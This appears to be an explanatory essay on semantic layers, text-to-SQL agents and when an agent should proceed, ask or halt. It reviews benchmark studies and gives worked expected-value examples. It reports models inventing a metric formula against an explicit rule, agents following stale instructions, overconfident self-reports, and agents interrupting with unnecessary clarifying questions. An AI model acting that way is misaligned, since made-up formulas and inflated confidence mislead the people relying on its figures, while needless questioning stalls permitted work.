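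It is easy to count the wrong thing. Suppose a garage has three repair orders, with 2, 1 and 4 lines of work. In a table with one row per line, `COUNT(*)` counts rows and returns 7, while `COUNT(DISTINCT repair_order_id)` counts each order number once and returns 3. If the three orders brought in £2,100, the average is £700 per order, but dividing by the number of rows gives £300.

Pillai (2026) reports this mistake in *GROUND*. When asked for the monthly number of repair orders, a model that had only the database's structure counted the lines. Pillai's system, also called GROUND, avoids the error because its definition of the metric (a defined quantity, such as revenue or a count of orders) contains the second formula. Dates also need care. An early version of GROUND returned nothing for the last quarter of 2025 because it searched for "Q4 2025" and the database stores "2025-Q4".

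A company can put its definitions in a document that an agent's model reads with each request, and rely on the model to apply them. Or it can build the definitions into software that writes the query. The model then chooses only a metric and any filters or groupings, and the software supplies the formula and connects the right tables.

### Tests with a document

The largest improvement comes from the drug company GSK. Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 60 questions from the user logs of the company's drug-safety database, which has more than 500 tables (*Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation*, 2025). GPT-4 wrote a correct query for 5 of the questions (8.3%) when given only a description of the tables, and for 47 (78.3%) when given a document in which safety experts explained the data in plain language.

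The document explained, for example, that a "new case" includes a case that has been assigned but not yet accepted. It also covered follow-up letters to patients, which the database doesn't track directly. To count them, a query has to search the case attachments for the label "FU Attempt", and GPT-4 couldn't infer this from the table descriptions.

The document described only 33 tables, so some of the gain might have come from the shorter list. Painter and colleagues checked this by giving GPT-4 the descriptions of 33 essential tables without the experts' explanations. It got 6 questions right (10%), and another 24 of its queries needed no more than two small corrections. The explanations evidently mattered much more than the shorter list.

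GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the size of this gain doesn't reliably predict how current models would perform. For each question, GPT-4 received only the seven passages that a search program ranked as most relevant, each about 1,000 characters long. In the first test, the passages came from a 290-page description of the database, so GPT-4 may have failed partly because it never saw the tables it needed. The document also contained the rule for the test question about follow-up letters, and a document that covered fewer of the questions would have helped less.

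Rumiantsau and Fokeev ran a similar comparison on newer models, using 100 questions about a sample retail database with 25 tables. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the database's structure and once with a short document added. They describe the document as 4 KB, but the 8,969 characters they report would take up about 9 KB. They left out one question because its reference query wouldn't run.

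| Model | Correct without the document | Correct with it | Questions right only with it | Questions right only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

Adding the document made far more difference than changing the model. It corrected some large errors. One table records each product's stock every day, and without the document the models often added up all the days, which gave totals about 1,000 times too high. They also took "last quarter" to mean the last quarter before today, although the data end in 2009. With the document, each model also answered incorrectly a few questions that it had got right without it (last column). Some of these new errors may be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per question.

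Even with the document, about a third of the answers were wrong. Many of the questions answered incorrectly needed statistics such as percentiles and correlations, or very long queries. Rumiantsau and Fokeev expect that a fuller document would fix these errors, but they did not test one.

They also have an interest in the result, because both work for Cube, a company that sells semantic layers. The analyst who wrote the document had not seen the questions "in their final form", so the analyst may have seen drafts. Their review of earlier work credits the GSK study to Bayer and to different authors, so a reader could easily mistake it for a second study with the same results.

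The paper mentions in passing, without giving figures, an experiment in which an agent had to look up equivalent knowledge with tools instead of receiving it with the question. The agent did no better than a model that had only the structure of the database. If that result holds up, a company can't assume that a definition will help just because an agent can find it.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer better evidence in *EntSQL*, and none of them works for a company whose main product is a semantic layer. They collected 1,066 questions from one company's real workloads, on subjects such as finance and human resources. They tested eight systems with the database structure alone, with a long document about the business, and with short extracts of the relevant rules, picked out by experts. Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did best in all three conditions. Human experts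 also wrote queries for a sample of 212 questions.

| Information supplied | Claude Code, all questions | Claude Code, sample | Human experts, sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 6.8% | 6.1% | 33.5% |
| Structure and long document | 15.9% | 14.6% | 46.2% |
| Structure and short extracts | 21.4% | 20.3% | 84.0% |

The experts scored 84%, so the extracts contained most of what a person needed. Claude Code had the same extracts and still failed on about four questions in five, so finding the right rule was only part of its difficulty. Liao and colleagues examined 982 failed queries from another model, Qwen 3.6 Max, and found that the main fault in 55% was a wrong filter. The long documents even lowered average accuracy slightly on questions about human resources. Stronger models have come out since, and they may apply the rules better.

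### Definitions that software enforces

GROUND gives the model business definitions, the approved ways to connect tables, and the limits on what the user may see. It then checks every query before running it. If a query breaks a rule, the model gets a list of the faults and up to three chances to fix them. Pillai, who works for the vehicle-services company Cox Automotive, compared GROUND with simpler systems on 100 questions about invented car dealers. Eighty-two of the questions had an answer in the data. All the systems used Claude Opus 4.8.

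| System | Correct, of the 82 answerable questions | Required filter missing, of all 100 | Access limits ignored, of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database structure only | 0% | 78% | 78% |
| Definitions in the prompt | 50% | 0% | 35% |
| GROUND | 95% | 0% | 0% |

The checks account for only part of that improvement. The model with only the structure wasn't given the rule that "service revenue" covers only closed orders from retail customers at active dealers, so it had little chance of answering correctly. The model with the definitions didn't receive the access limits, so it could hardly have followed them. GROUND's checks sent back only 9 of the 82 queries, but GROUND answered 37 more questions correctly than the model with definitions alone, so most of those extra correct answers must have come from the additional information rather than the checks.

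Pillai also tested the systems on 40 questions about real American vehicle-safety records, with reference answers written by hand. Definitions alone made almost no difference: accuracy was 68% with them and 65% with the structure only. GROUND scored 100%, then 97% in three later runs.

The checks are more useful for guaranteeing that queries include required filters and stay within the user's access. In harder tests with four models, GROUND never ran a query that broke either rule. This held even with Llama 3.3 70B, an older model that got only a quarter of those answers right. Software can verify that a query contains a filter much more easily than it can verify that the query answers the question.

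GROUND's definitions also list terms that have no approved formula. For customer lifetime value, an estimate of how much a customer is worth over the years, the entry reads "Not defined in the semantic layer. Do not invent a formula." Like the status codes for ambiguous concepts in the map to ICD-10-CM, the entry marks a gap so that nobody fills it with a guess.

No such list can cover every term a user might think of. Pillai therefore wrote 16 questions about plausible metrics that were neither defined nor on the list, such as "injury rate". Claude Opus 4.8 usually declined to calculate them, but it made up a formula for "year-over-year change" in all three runs. The checks could have caught this only if they had rejected every calculation without an approved definition, which would also have blocked many harmless ones.

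*A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases* (Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon, 2026) reports the most impressive score, with 515 of 547 tasks solved in Spider2-snow, a demanding benchmark of business databases. The agent chooses metrics, software turns that choice into a query, and the agent uses the query as a guide for writing its own, more complex one. But people had written a semantic layer for each database, and Kim and colleagues warn that such descriptions can drift towards containing the answers to known test questions. A high score would then show how well the layer covers the test questions, and a company's next question may not be among them.

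### Do semantic layers turn wrong numbers into refusals?

Supporters of semantic layers also argue that the layers make failures safer. Rumiantsau and Fokeev write that when a semantic layer fails, it typically gives no answer, whereas a model that writes its own queries returns a confident wrong number. They cite *Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026), a blog post from dbt Labs, which also sells a semantic layer. The post makes a stronger claim about the semantic layer: "It never silently returns wrong data."

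The post doesn't support this with a count of refusals and wrong numbers. Ganz and Perigaud measured accuracy on 11 insurance questions, running each one 20 times. Three needed connections between tables that the layer couldn't express, according to dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark*. The two main models scored 100% on the other eight and 0% on these three. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* (2026) attributes the zeros to the missing connections, so the models probably refused to answer, but a score of 0% shows only that no answer was correct.

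Even on the eight questions that the layer could answer, Claude Opus 4.6 was right only about 87% of the time. For a later test, dbt Labs had a model add three tables so that the layer covered all 11 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then got 98.2% right, though dbt Labs doesn't say in its post whether the remaining 1.8% were refusals or wrong numbers. Sonnet also got 90% right by writing its own queries on the improved tables, so better-organised data accounted for much of the progress.

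The design of these systems supports a narrower claim. The software returns an error if the model requests a metric that doesn't exist, but if the model requests a real metric that isn't the one the user meant, the user gets a correctly calculated value for the wrong metric. For example, a company that defines revenue both before and after refunds still depends on the model to choose between them.

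Lee counted the different kinds of failure in a small test of an agent that uses written definitions and fixed rules. Of the agent's 37 answers, 13 (35%) were to questions where it should have asked for clarification or declined. For a larger model without the definitions or rules, 75% of the answers were wrong or should not have been given.

### When the written definition is wrong

People make mistakes when they write definitions, even short ones. The database benchmark BIRD supplies notes that explain the terms in its questions. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes a question about "at least 200 movies" whose note defined the condition as more than 200, which leaves out anything with exactly 200. A note reproduced in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) equates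 grades 1 to 12 with "K-12", which also includes kindergarten. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite audits in which roughly 7 to 10% of BIRD's notes were missing or incorrect.

An agent that follows a wrong definition can make the same mistake every time, and that consistency may make its answers look more trustworthy. Lee points out that both of the agent's automatic checks rely on the same definitions as its queries, so an error in a definition can pass both. GROUND's checks have the same weakness. To find the error, someone has to compare the result with a figure that doesn't depend on the definition, such as the total in the audited accounts.

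### When the definition is out of date

A definition that was right when written can become wrong when the business or the database changes. The best evidence of what agents do then comes from programming, where they work with a file of project instructions. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), researchers left one outdated line in such a file and gave agents bugs to fix. Agents used an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and an outdated folder in 55 of 80, and they almost never mentioned the instruction file first. When the outdated line gave a file's old location, agents found the right file within two steps, and none of the 84 runs used the old location.

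Correcting the line stopped the errors completely. Deleting it was less effective in the folder case, where agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs. If a company removes an outdated definition without replacing it, its agent may therefore still guess the old meaning.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) found that agents can follow outdated text even when they recognise that the code contradicts it. The paper suggests training models to treat rules and descriptions differently. An agent should follow a rule such as "Run the tests before you commit", but it can check a description such as "We use print for progress messages" against the code. Business definitions contain both. "Revenue is after refunds" is a rule that only its owner can change, but an agent can check whether the `orders` table still has a column for refunds.

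Showing an agent the old and new versions of a definition together may also be risky. In *When Context Changes* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes gave wrong answers about the current facts when they had a long history of updates, but answered every matching question correctly when they had only the current facts. This suggests storing every version but giving the agent only the one that applies to the request.

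Some requests need an older version of a business definition. A manager who wants to reproduce last year's report, for example, needs last year's definition. *Verifying Text-to-SQL Queries under Changing Business Semantics* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore attaches to each request a definition version and a cutoff date for the information the query may use.

When a company updates a definition, queries written earlier still use the old one. Suppose a company makes a £100 sale in January and refunds £20 in February. Under the old definition, the refund counts in February, so January's revenue is £100. Under the new one, it counts in the month of the original sale, so January's revenue is £80. If the database holds no refunds yet, both definitions give £100, so someone who tests the old query will see the right answer and may wrongly conclude that it is safe to keep.

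In the main experiment, two small language models wrote queries for 32 pairs of old and new definitions. Zhu and colleagues ran the queries on hundreds of small invented datasets and counted a query as wrong if it violated the definition on any of them. Of the 64 queries written for an old definition, 56 were wrong under the new one.

The change of definition caused only some of those errors. The same models also failed in 88 of 128 cases when the researchers tested queries against the definitions the queries were written for. Larger models would probably make fewer mistakes, so neither figure is a good estimate for a company that uses a current model. The results on how to test a query are more useful. Of all 144 failed queries, 63 gave the correct answer on the current data. Testing on eight datasets, chosen to make different definitions give different results, exposed 137 of the 144 and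 wrongly rejected none of the 36 queries that passed every test. The remaining 12 cases counted as "unresolved".

These tests measure whether a query matches a definition. Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that the business has approved the definition, so a perfect score would not show that the company had defined revenue sensibly.

### When departments disagree

An accurate, up-to-date definition may still not suit everyone who uses the term. *Data Engineering Patterns for Cross-System Reconciliation in Regulated Enterprises* (2026) describes broadband companies whose billing and network departments report different numbers of subscribers. Say a company has 900 paying customers, 50 on a free trial and 30 suspended for late payment. Billing might count 930, because it expects money from the suspended customers. The network team might count 950, because the trial customers use its cables.

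The paper's remedy is a single definition of "active subscriber" with clear rules for trial, pending and suspended accounts. That works if the departments can accept the same number. If each needs its own count, a single definition would give one of them the wrong figure, so it makes more sense to write two, such as "billed subscribers" and "connected subscribers".

Having two definitions also makes the ambiguity easy for software to detect. Lee's agent looks up each term in its list of metrics. "Gross revenue" matches one metric, so the agent can answer, but "revenue" matches two, so it asks which one the user means. This lookup works even if the model misses the ambiguity, as agents often do, but it requires somebody to have written down both meanings.

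The final test didn't include this situation, because all 16 of its ambiguous questions used undefined terms. During development, Lee tried letting the model choose between the matching metrics. The model avoided a few needless clarifying questions, but it also answered about four times as many truly ambiguous questions.

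## When should an agent proceed, ask or halt?

An agent that finds two metrics called "revenue", or no definition of "inactive", can proceed on the most likely reading, ask someone which reading is right, or halt. How much harm a mistake would cause often determines the right choice, regardless of how confident the agent is.

### The expected value of each option

The expected value of a choice is its average result if the same situation came up many times. Let *p* be the chance that the likeliest reading is right, *V* the value of acting on the right reading, *W* the value of acting on a wrong one (negative if it does harm), and *c* the cost of a question. Then

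guess = *pV* + (1 − *p*)*W*

ask = *V* − *c*

halt = 0.

Suppose a manager tells an agent to suspend inactive accounts. Suspending the right accounts saves $8,000, but suspending the wrong ones locks out paying customers and costs $60,000. The agent's reading of "inactive" has an 80% chance of being right, and asking a question takes $50 of the manager's time. The same manager also wants a draft chart of active customers. A correct chart is worth $200, and one the agent has to redo is still worth $100, because most of the work carries over.

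| | Suspend the accounts | Draft the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the reading is right | $8,000 | $200 |
| Value if it is wrong | −$60,000 | $100 |
| Guess | −$5,600 | $180 |
| Ask | $7,950 | $150 |
| Halt | $0 | $0 |

The agent should ask before it suspends anything, but it should go ahead with the chart. It is equally sure of its reading in both tasks, so a rule such as "ask if you are less than 90% sure" would lead to the wrong choice in one of them.

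Subtracting the first formula from the second shows when a question pays for itself:

(1 − *p*)(*V* − *W*) > *c*.

The left side is the chance of a misreading multiplied by the difference it makes. For the accounts that is 0.2 × $68,000 = $13,600, far more than $50. For the chart it is 0.2 × $100 = $20, less than $50. To skip the question, the agent would have to be more than 99.9% sure of its reading for the accounts, but only more than 50% sure for the chart.

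A wrong chart costs little only if somebody notices the error, so the agent should write the definition it used beside the chart, for example "active = logged in within 30 days". If it doesn't, a wrong chart might end up in a board presentation. If that cost $5,000, guessing would be worth 0.8 × $200 − 0.2 × $5,000 = −$840, and the agent should have asked.

### When nobody can answer, or the answer is wrong

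If the manager is away and nobody else knows the intent, the agent has to choose between guessing and halting. Guessing is better than halting only if

*p* > −*W* / (*V* − *W*),

which for the accounts is 60,000 / 68,000, or about 88%. At 80%, the agent should halt and report which readings it found and who could choose between them. Waiting isn't always free, though. If the inactive accounts were a security risk, each day of delay would have a cost, and the value of halting would fall below zero.

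The agent can sometimes do part of the job while it waits for an answer. Of the online shop's four customers, Dev counted as inactive under all three readings, so an agent could suspend Dev's account and leave the other three until someone replies. This avoids the risk of choosing the wrong reading from the agent's list, but suspending Dev could still be a mistake if the correct reading is one the agent never considered.

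The formula for asking assumes that the reply is always right, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. If a reply leads to the right action only 95% of the time, asking about the accounts is worth 0.95 × $8,000 − 0.05 × $60,000 − $50 = $4,550. At 88%, it is worth −$210. The manager might misunderstand the question, and even a perfect reply can't restore a distinction that the data no longer contains.

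### Dry runs and reversible steps

A dry run shows what an action would do without doing it. Before suspending any accounts, the agent could show the manager how many its filter selects, along with a few customers' names and last order dates. People who struggle to define "inactive" may still recognise a customer who doesn't belong on the list.

Suppose that checking the list costs $100 and that the manager catches nine out of ten wrong readings, which the agent then corrects. If the agent has already asked a question and the reply is 95% reliable, 0.5% of cases would still go wrong. The expected value is 0.995 × $8,000 − 0.005 × $60,000 − $150 = $7,510, compared with $4,550 for the question alone. If the reply were perfectly reliable, the dry run would add $100 to the cost without preventing any errors.

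Making the action reversible also helps, because it reduces the cost of a mistake. If the company let suspended customers reopen their accounts with one click, a wrong suspension might cost $1,000 instead of $60,000, and guessing would then be worth $6,200. Asking would still be better, at $7,950, but if nobody could answer, the agent should now proceed instead of halting. The $1,000 figure depends on customers finding the link. A reversible mistake can also last a long time if nobody notices it, as the wrong drug identifiers did.

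### Can an agent estimate the chance that it is right?

In principle, an agent could state its own value for *p*. Matsnev (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*. At each step, the agent gave one score for its confidence in the next action and another for how much the request left open. The second score ran from 0, for a fully specified request, to 1, for one with critical details missing. The agent had to ask if this score was 0.5 or higher.

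Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two benchmarks, one about online shopping and one about household chores, so that "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". Five models attempted the tasks, and they were better at choosing which ones to ask about when they gave the separate score than when they gave only a confidence score. The average F1, calculated from the published results, rose from 0.39 to 0.68 for chores and from 0.18 to 0.46 for shopping.

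The averages combine very different results. With the separate score, GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the vague chores, and 94% of the chores it asked about were vague. In the shopping tasks, it asked about only 11% of the vague requests, and most of its questions were about requests that were already complete. When Matsnev raised the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of vague chores GPT-5.1 asked about fell from about 48% to about 4%.

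A request can leave something open that hardly matters, so the score for the request does not estimate *p*. The confidence score comes closer, but GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its actual success rate on every benchmark, by an average of 24 to 66 percentage points. Some of that gap comes from ordinary mistakes in carrying out the task, not from misreading it. Matsnev concludes that the scores can help rank attempts by reliability, but that nobody should treat them as probabilities without correcting them first.

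The extra instructions may also have distracted the agents. Across all the benchmarks, including some without planted gaps, average task success was 28.6% with the simple confidence score and 27.0% with both scores. That difference is small enough to be chance, but Matsnev found failed runs in which the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was vague and little on the task. The study recorded whether an agent asked questions, but not how many.

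Overconfidence does the most damage when nobody is available to answer the agent's question. Suppose the agent is 95% sure about the accounts but is right only 80% of the time. It expects to gain $4,600 by guessing, so it goes ahead, and the company loses $5,600 on average. If the manager is available, the same overconfidence does no harm, because the rule still favours asking at 95%. The rule fails when the agent has not noticed a second reading at all, as often happened in the experiments on ambiguous requests. The agent then behaves as if *p* were 1 and never compares the options.

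So when a mistake could do serious harm, it is safer to base the rule on the action than on the agent's confidence. A company could require a confirmed definition before any agent suspends accounts, however sure the agent is. Reported confidence can still help with tasks where neither proceeding wrongly nor stopping unnecessarily does much harm.

### A classifier that flagged 6 maps and needed 17 corrections

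In *LLMs can support automated mapping of ICD to SNOMED concepts*, Dymshyts, Ostropolets and Schuemie (2026) used a model's confidence to decide when a person should step in. They had language models judge existing mappings from ICD-10-CM to SNOMED CT and give each pair one of the five match labels, from *equal* to *incorrect*.

First, GPT-4o removed words such as "unspecified" and "other" from the source medical code's name. If the remaining words matched the target's, a program labelled the pair equal. Otherwise, OpenAI's o3 chose a label and rated its own confidence as high, moderate or low. A high rating ended the process. If the rating was lower, o3 had to reconsider, and if it then chose a different label, it made a third attempt to break the tie. A person had to review the pair only if all three attempts gave different labels.

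The team ran this on 715 one-to-one maps from the ICD-10-CM chapter on mental disorders, and the process flagged 6 for manual review. A medical professional reviewed all the pairs and corrected 17 labels, because the model had confused harmful use of a substance, abuse of it, and disorders related to its use. At least 11 of those 17 had not been flagged.

That is still a good result for a first pass, since the expert left about 98% of the labels unchanged. However, the expert was checking labels the model had already assigned, and may have accepted some that an independent mapper would not have chosen. The published category counts add up to 726, not 715, so the share of maps labelled equal can only be given as roughly seven in ten. Dymshyts and colleagues also link their automation rate of 97.6% to the six flags, but six flags out of 715 would give 99.2%, and the lower figure matches the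 17 corrections.

Asking the same model again is a weak check on this kind of mistake, because a model that misunderstands "harmful use" will probably misunderstand it again. The team found that repeated runs gave consistent results, but that doesn't show the results were right. The errors were all in one topic, so a reviewer who checked a few maps from every topic would have had a good chance of finding them.

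The first step can also remove a distinction that later steps cannot detect. "Other frontotemporal neurocognitive disorder" is a residual code. Without the word "other", it looked like the name of the whole category, and o3 labelled it equal to "Frontotemporal dementia" with high confidence. Many researchers would accept that match, but o3's confidence applied to the shortened name, so it gave no sign of what had been removed.

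### Training models to ask useful questions

Other researchers have trained models to decide when a question is worth asking. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to watch an agent at work. After each tool call, the small model either asks the user a question or stays silent. Its reward in training was the information gain, which measures how far the question and its answer raised the probability that the model gave to the user's true goal:

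reward = (1/*L*) × [ln *P*(goal, given the answer) − ln *P*(goal, before the question)].

*L*, the length of the written goal, keeps long goals from counting for more. If an answer raises the probability of the true goal from 20% to 60%, the part in brackets is ln 3, or about 1.1. The reward is zero if the model stays silent or the answer adds nothing, and negative if the answer makes the true goal look less likely. The simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific, relevant questions, so the model couldn't earn a reward by asking "Can you tell me more?"

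They tested it on customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, with five models as the agent. Average success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. When a larger model without the training asked the questions, it asked 2.6 per task and success fell slightly, to 23.0%.

The modest gain reflects the agents' abilities as well as the questions. One of the five agents succeeded on 15.4% of tasks when the requests were vague, and on only 18% when Deng and colleagues gave it the full intent at the start. Most of its failures had other causes that no question to the user would have prevented.

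*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) presents CIGAsk, a method that uses a similar reward for how much an answer helps and adds a second reward for the decision to ask. In training, the model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question and loses 0.3 for answering an ambiguous question without asking or for asking about a clear one. It gains nothing extra for answering a clear question directly.

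On a test of questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones. It scored 0.795 for overlap between its answers and the correct ones, compared with 0.581 for a version that had only the first stage of training and never asked. When told only that it could ask, the untrained model did so more often for clear questions (41.0%) than for ambiguous ones (32.9%).

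The model asks for clarification on 26% of clear questions, which make up about 84% of this dataset. In a typical thousand questions, it would ask for clarification on 218 of the 840 clear ones and roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones, so about six in ten of its interruptions would be unnecessary. Without the reward for deciding when to ask, it would interrupt only about 57 times per thousand, but it would miss most of the ambiguous questions and its score would fall to 0.736.

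The training reward also sets how heavily each kind of mistake counts. If *a* is the chance that a question is ambiguous, asking scores 0.3*a* − 0.3(1 − *a*) on average, and answering directly scores −0.3*a*. On this part of the reward alone, asking is better whenever *a* is above one third. In the accounts example, the agent should ask if the chance of a misreading is above 1 in 1,360, but in the chart example only if it is above 1 in 2. A model trained to a single threshold would therefore tend to ask too seldom about the accounts and too often about the chart. Li and colleagues advise anyone who deploys the method to adjust the size of this reward to suit their users.

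### How many questions are worth their cost?

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions help and which waste the user's time. They removed information from bug reports and let a model question a simulated user before a coding agent began work. Error messages seemed to be the most useful information to recover, although the ranking was uncertain. The simulated user was most likely to answer questions that asked for something a user could see or do, such as sharing a screenshot. As the model asked more questions, the user could answer a smaller share of them, and the agent's success levelled off.

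They then trained a model called CLARITI to ask questions that were relevant, answerable and not already answered in the report. The agent fixed 36.8% of 250 faults with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of three faults. The two models did about equally well, but CLARITI asked 3.0 questions on average and GPT-5 asked 5.1. With the complete reports, the agent fixed 41.6%.

The rule for comparing guessing with asking also applies to these methods. If each question costs $50 and a failed task costs nothing, a successful task must be worth at least the amount in the last column for the questions to pay for themselves. That amount is the cost of the questions divided by the increase in the success rate.

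| Who asks | Success without questions | Success with questions | Questions per task | Task value needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues' trained model | 23.6% | 27.3% | 1.2 | about $1,620 |
| Larger model without that training | 23.6% | 23.0% | 2.6 | never pays |
| CLARITI | 22.4% | 36.8% | 3.0 | about $1,040 |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 5.1 | about $1,930 |
| GPT-5 nano | 22.4% | 29.6% | 5.2 | about $3,610 |

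The first two rows come from customer service and the other three from programming, so only rows within each group are comparable. The values would be lower if failures did harm, or if answering five questions at once took the user less than five times the effort of answering one. They would probably be higher with real users than with simulated ones.

Unhelpful questions can also make the agent's work worse. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left out the reward for answerable questions, their model still asked 2.5 questions per task, but the agent fixed only 24.4% of the faults, barely more than with no questions. Deng and colleagues found that success rose with a moderate limit on questions, then levelled off or fell as they raised the limit further. They suspect that irrelevant exchanges distract the agent.

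### What developers tell their models

The guidance that makers of the leading models publish on how their models should behave reflects the same trade-off. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should work out which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and "ask clarifying questions as appropriate." It should take extra care with tools whose effects are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

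*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi's overview of an earlier edition, lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the guidelines, the spec's weakest level of authority. A user or developer can override a guideline implicitly if the context makes their wishes clear. A company that describes its agent as fully automatic might therefore discourage it from asking questions without intending to.

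In Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Askell and Carlsmith write that the model should look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and should ask "in cases of genuine ambiguity". But they also list asking "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks" among the habits that make the model annoying and less useful. The model should weigh a harm partly by how reversible it is and how many people it affects.

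The constitution also suggests imagining that 1,000 different users had sent the same message and choosing the best response to all of them. It applies this mainly to requests that some people might misuse, but the exercise also works for ambiguous instructions. If 1,000 managers wrote "suspend the inactive accounts" and the agent used the most likely reading every time, 800 companies would gain $8,000 each and 200 would lose $60,000 each. Asking all 1,000 managers would cost $50,000 and avoid $12 million in losses.

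This guidance describes what the developers are aiming for. OpenAI states that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic warns that its model may fall short of the constitution. Phrases such as "as appropriate" and "more than necessary" also don't set a precise threshold. A company that uses an agent can set that threshold better than the model's developer can, because the company knows how much a wrong suspension would harm it and the developer doesn't.

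### Keeping questions rare enough to work

The $50 for a question covers one interruption, but frequent interruptions may also change how people respond. A manager who has approved fifty harmless dry runs in a week may approve the next one without reading it. Suppose the agent skips the question about the accounts and relies on a $100 dry run alone. This plan is worth $6,540 if the manager catches 90% of wrong readings, but −$1,620 if the manager catches only 30%, in which case the company would do better to leave the accounts alone. The plan breaks even if the manager catches about 42%.

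It therefore makes sense for an agent to ask for confirmation only before actions where a mistake would be damaging and hard to reverse, and to state its assumption in all other cases. The damage a mistake would cause is a better basis for deciding which of an agent's questions are required and which are optional than I-MAGIC's test of whether a code is valid.

A company can also reduce the number of questions by recording the answers. For a single chart, a $50 question costs more than the $20 it is expected to save. But if the company adds the manager's answer to its written definitions, it saves $20 on every later chart that uses the term, so the question pays for itself by the third chart. Like any written definition, the entry needs an owner and a date.
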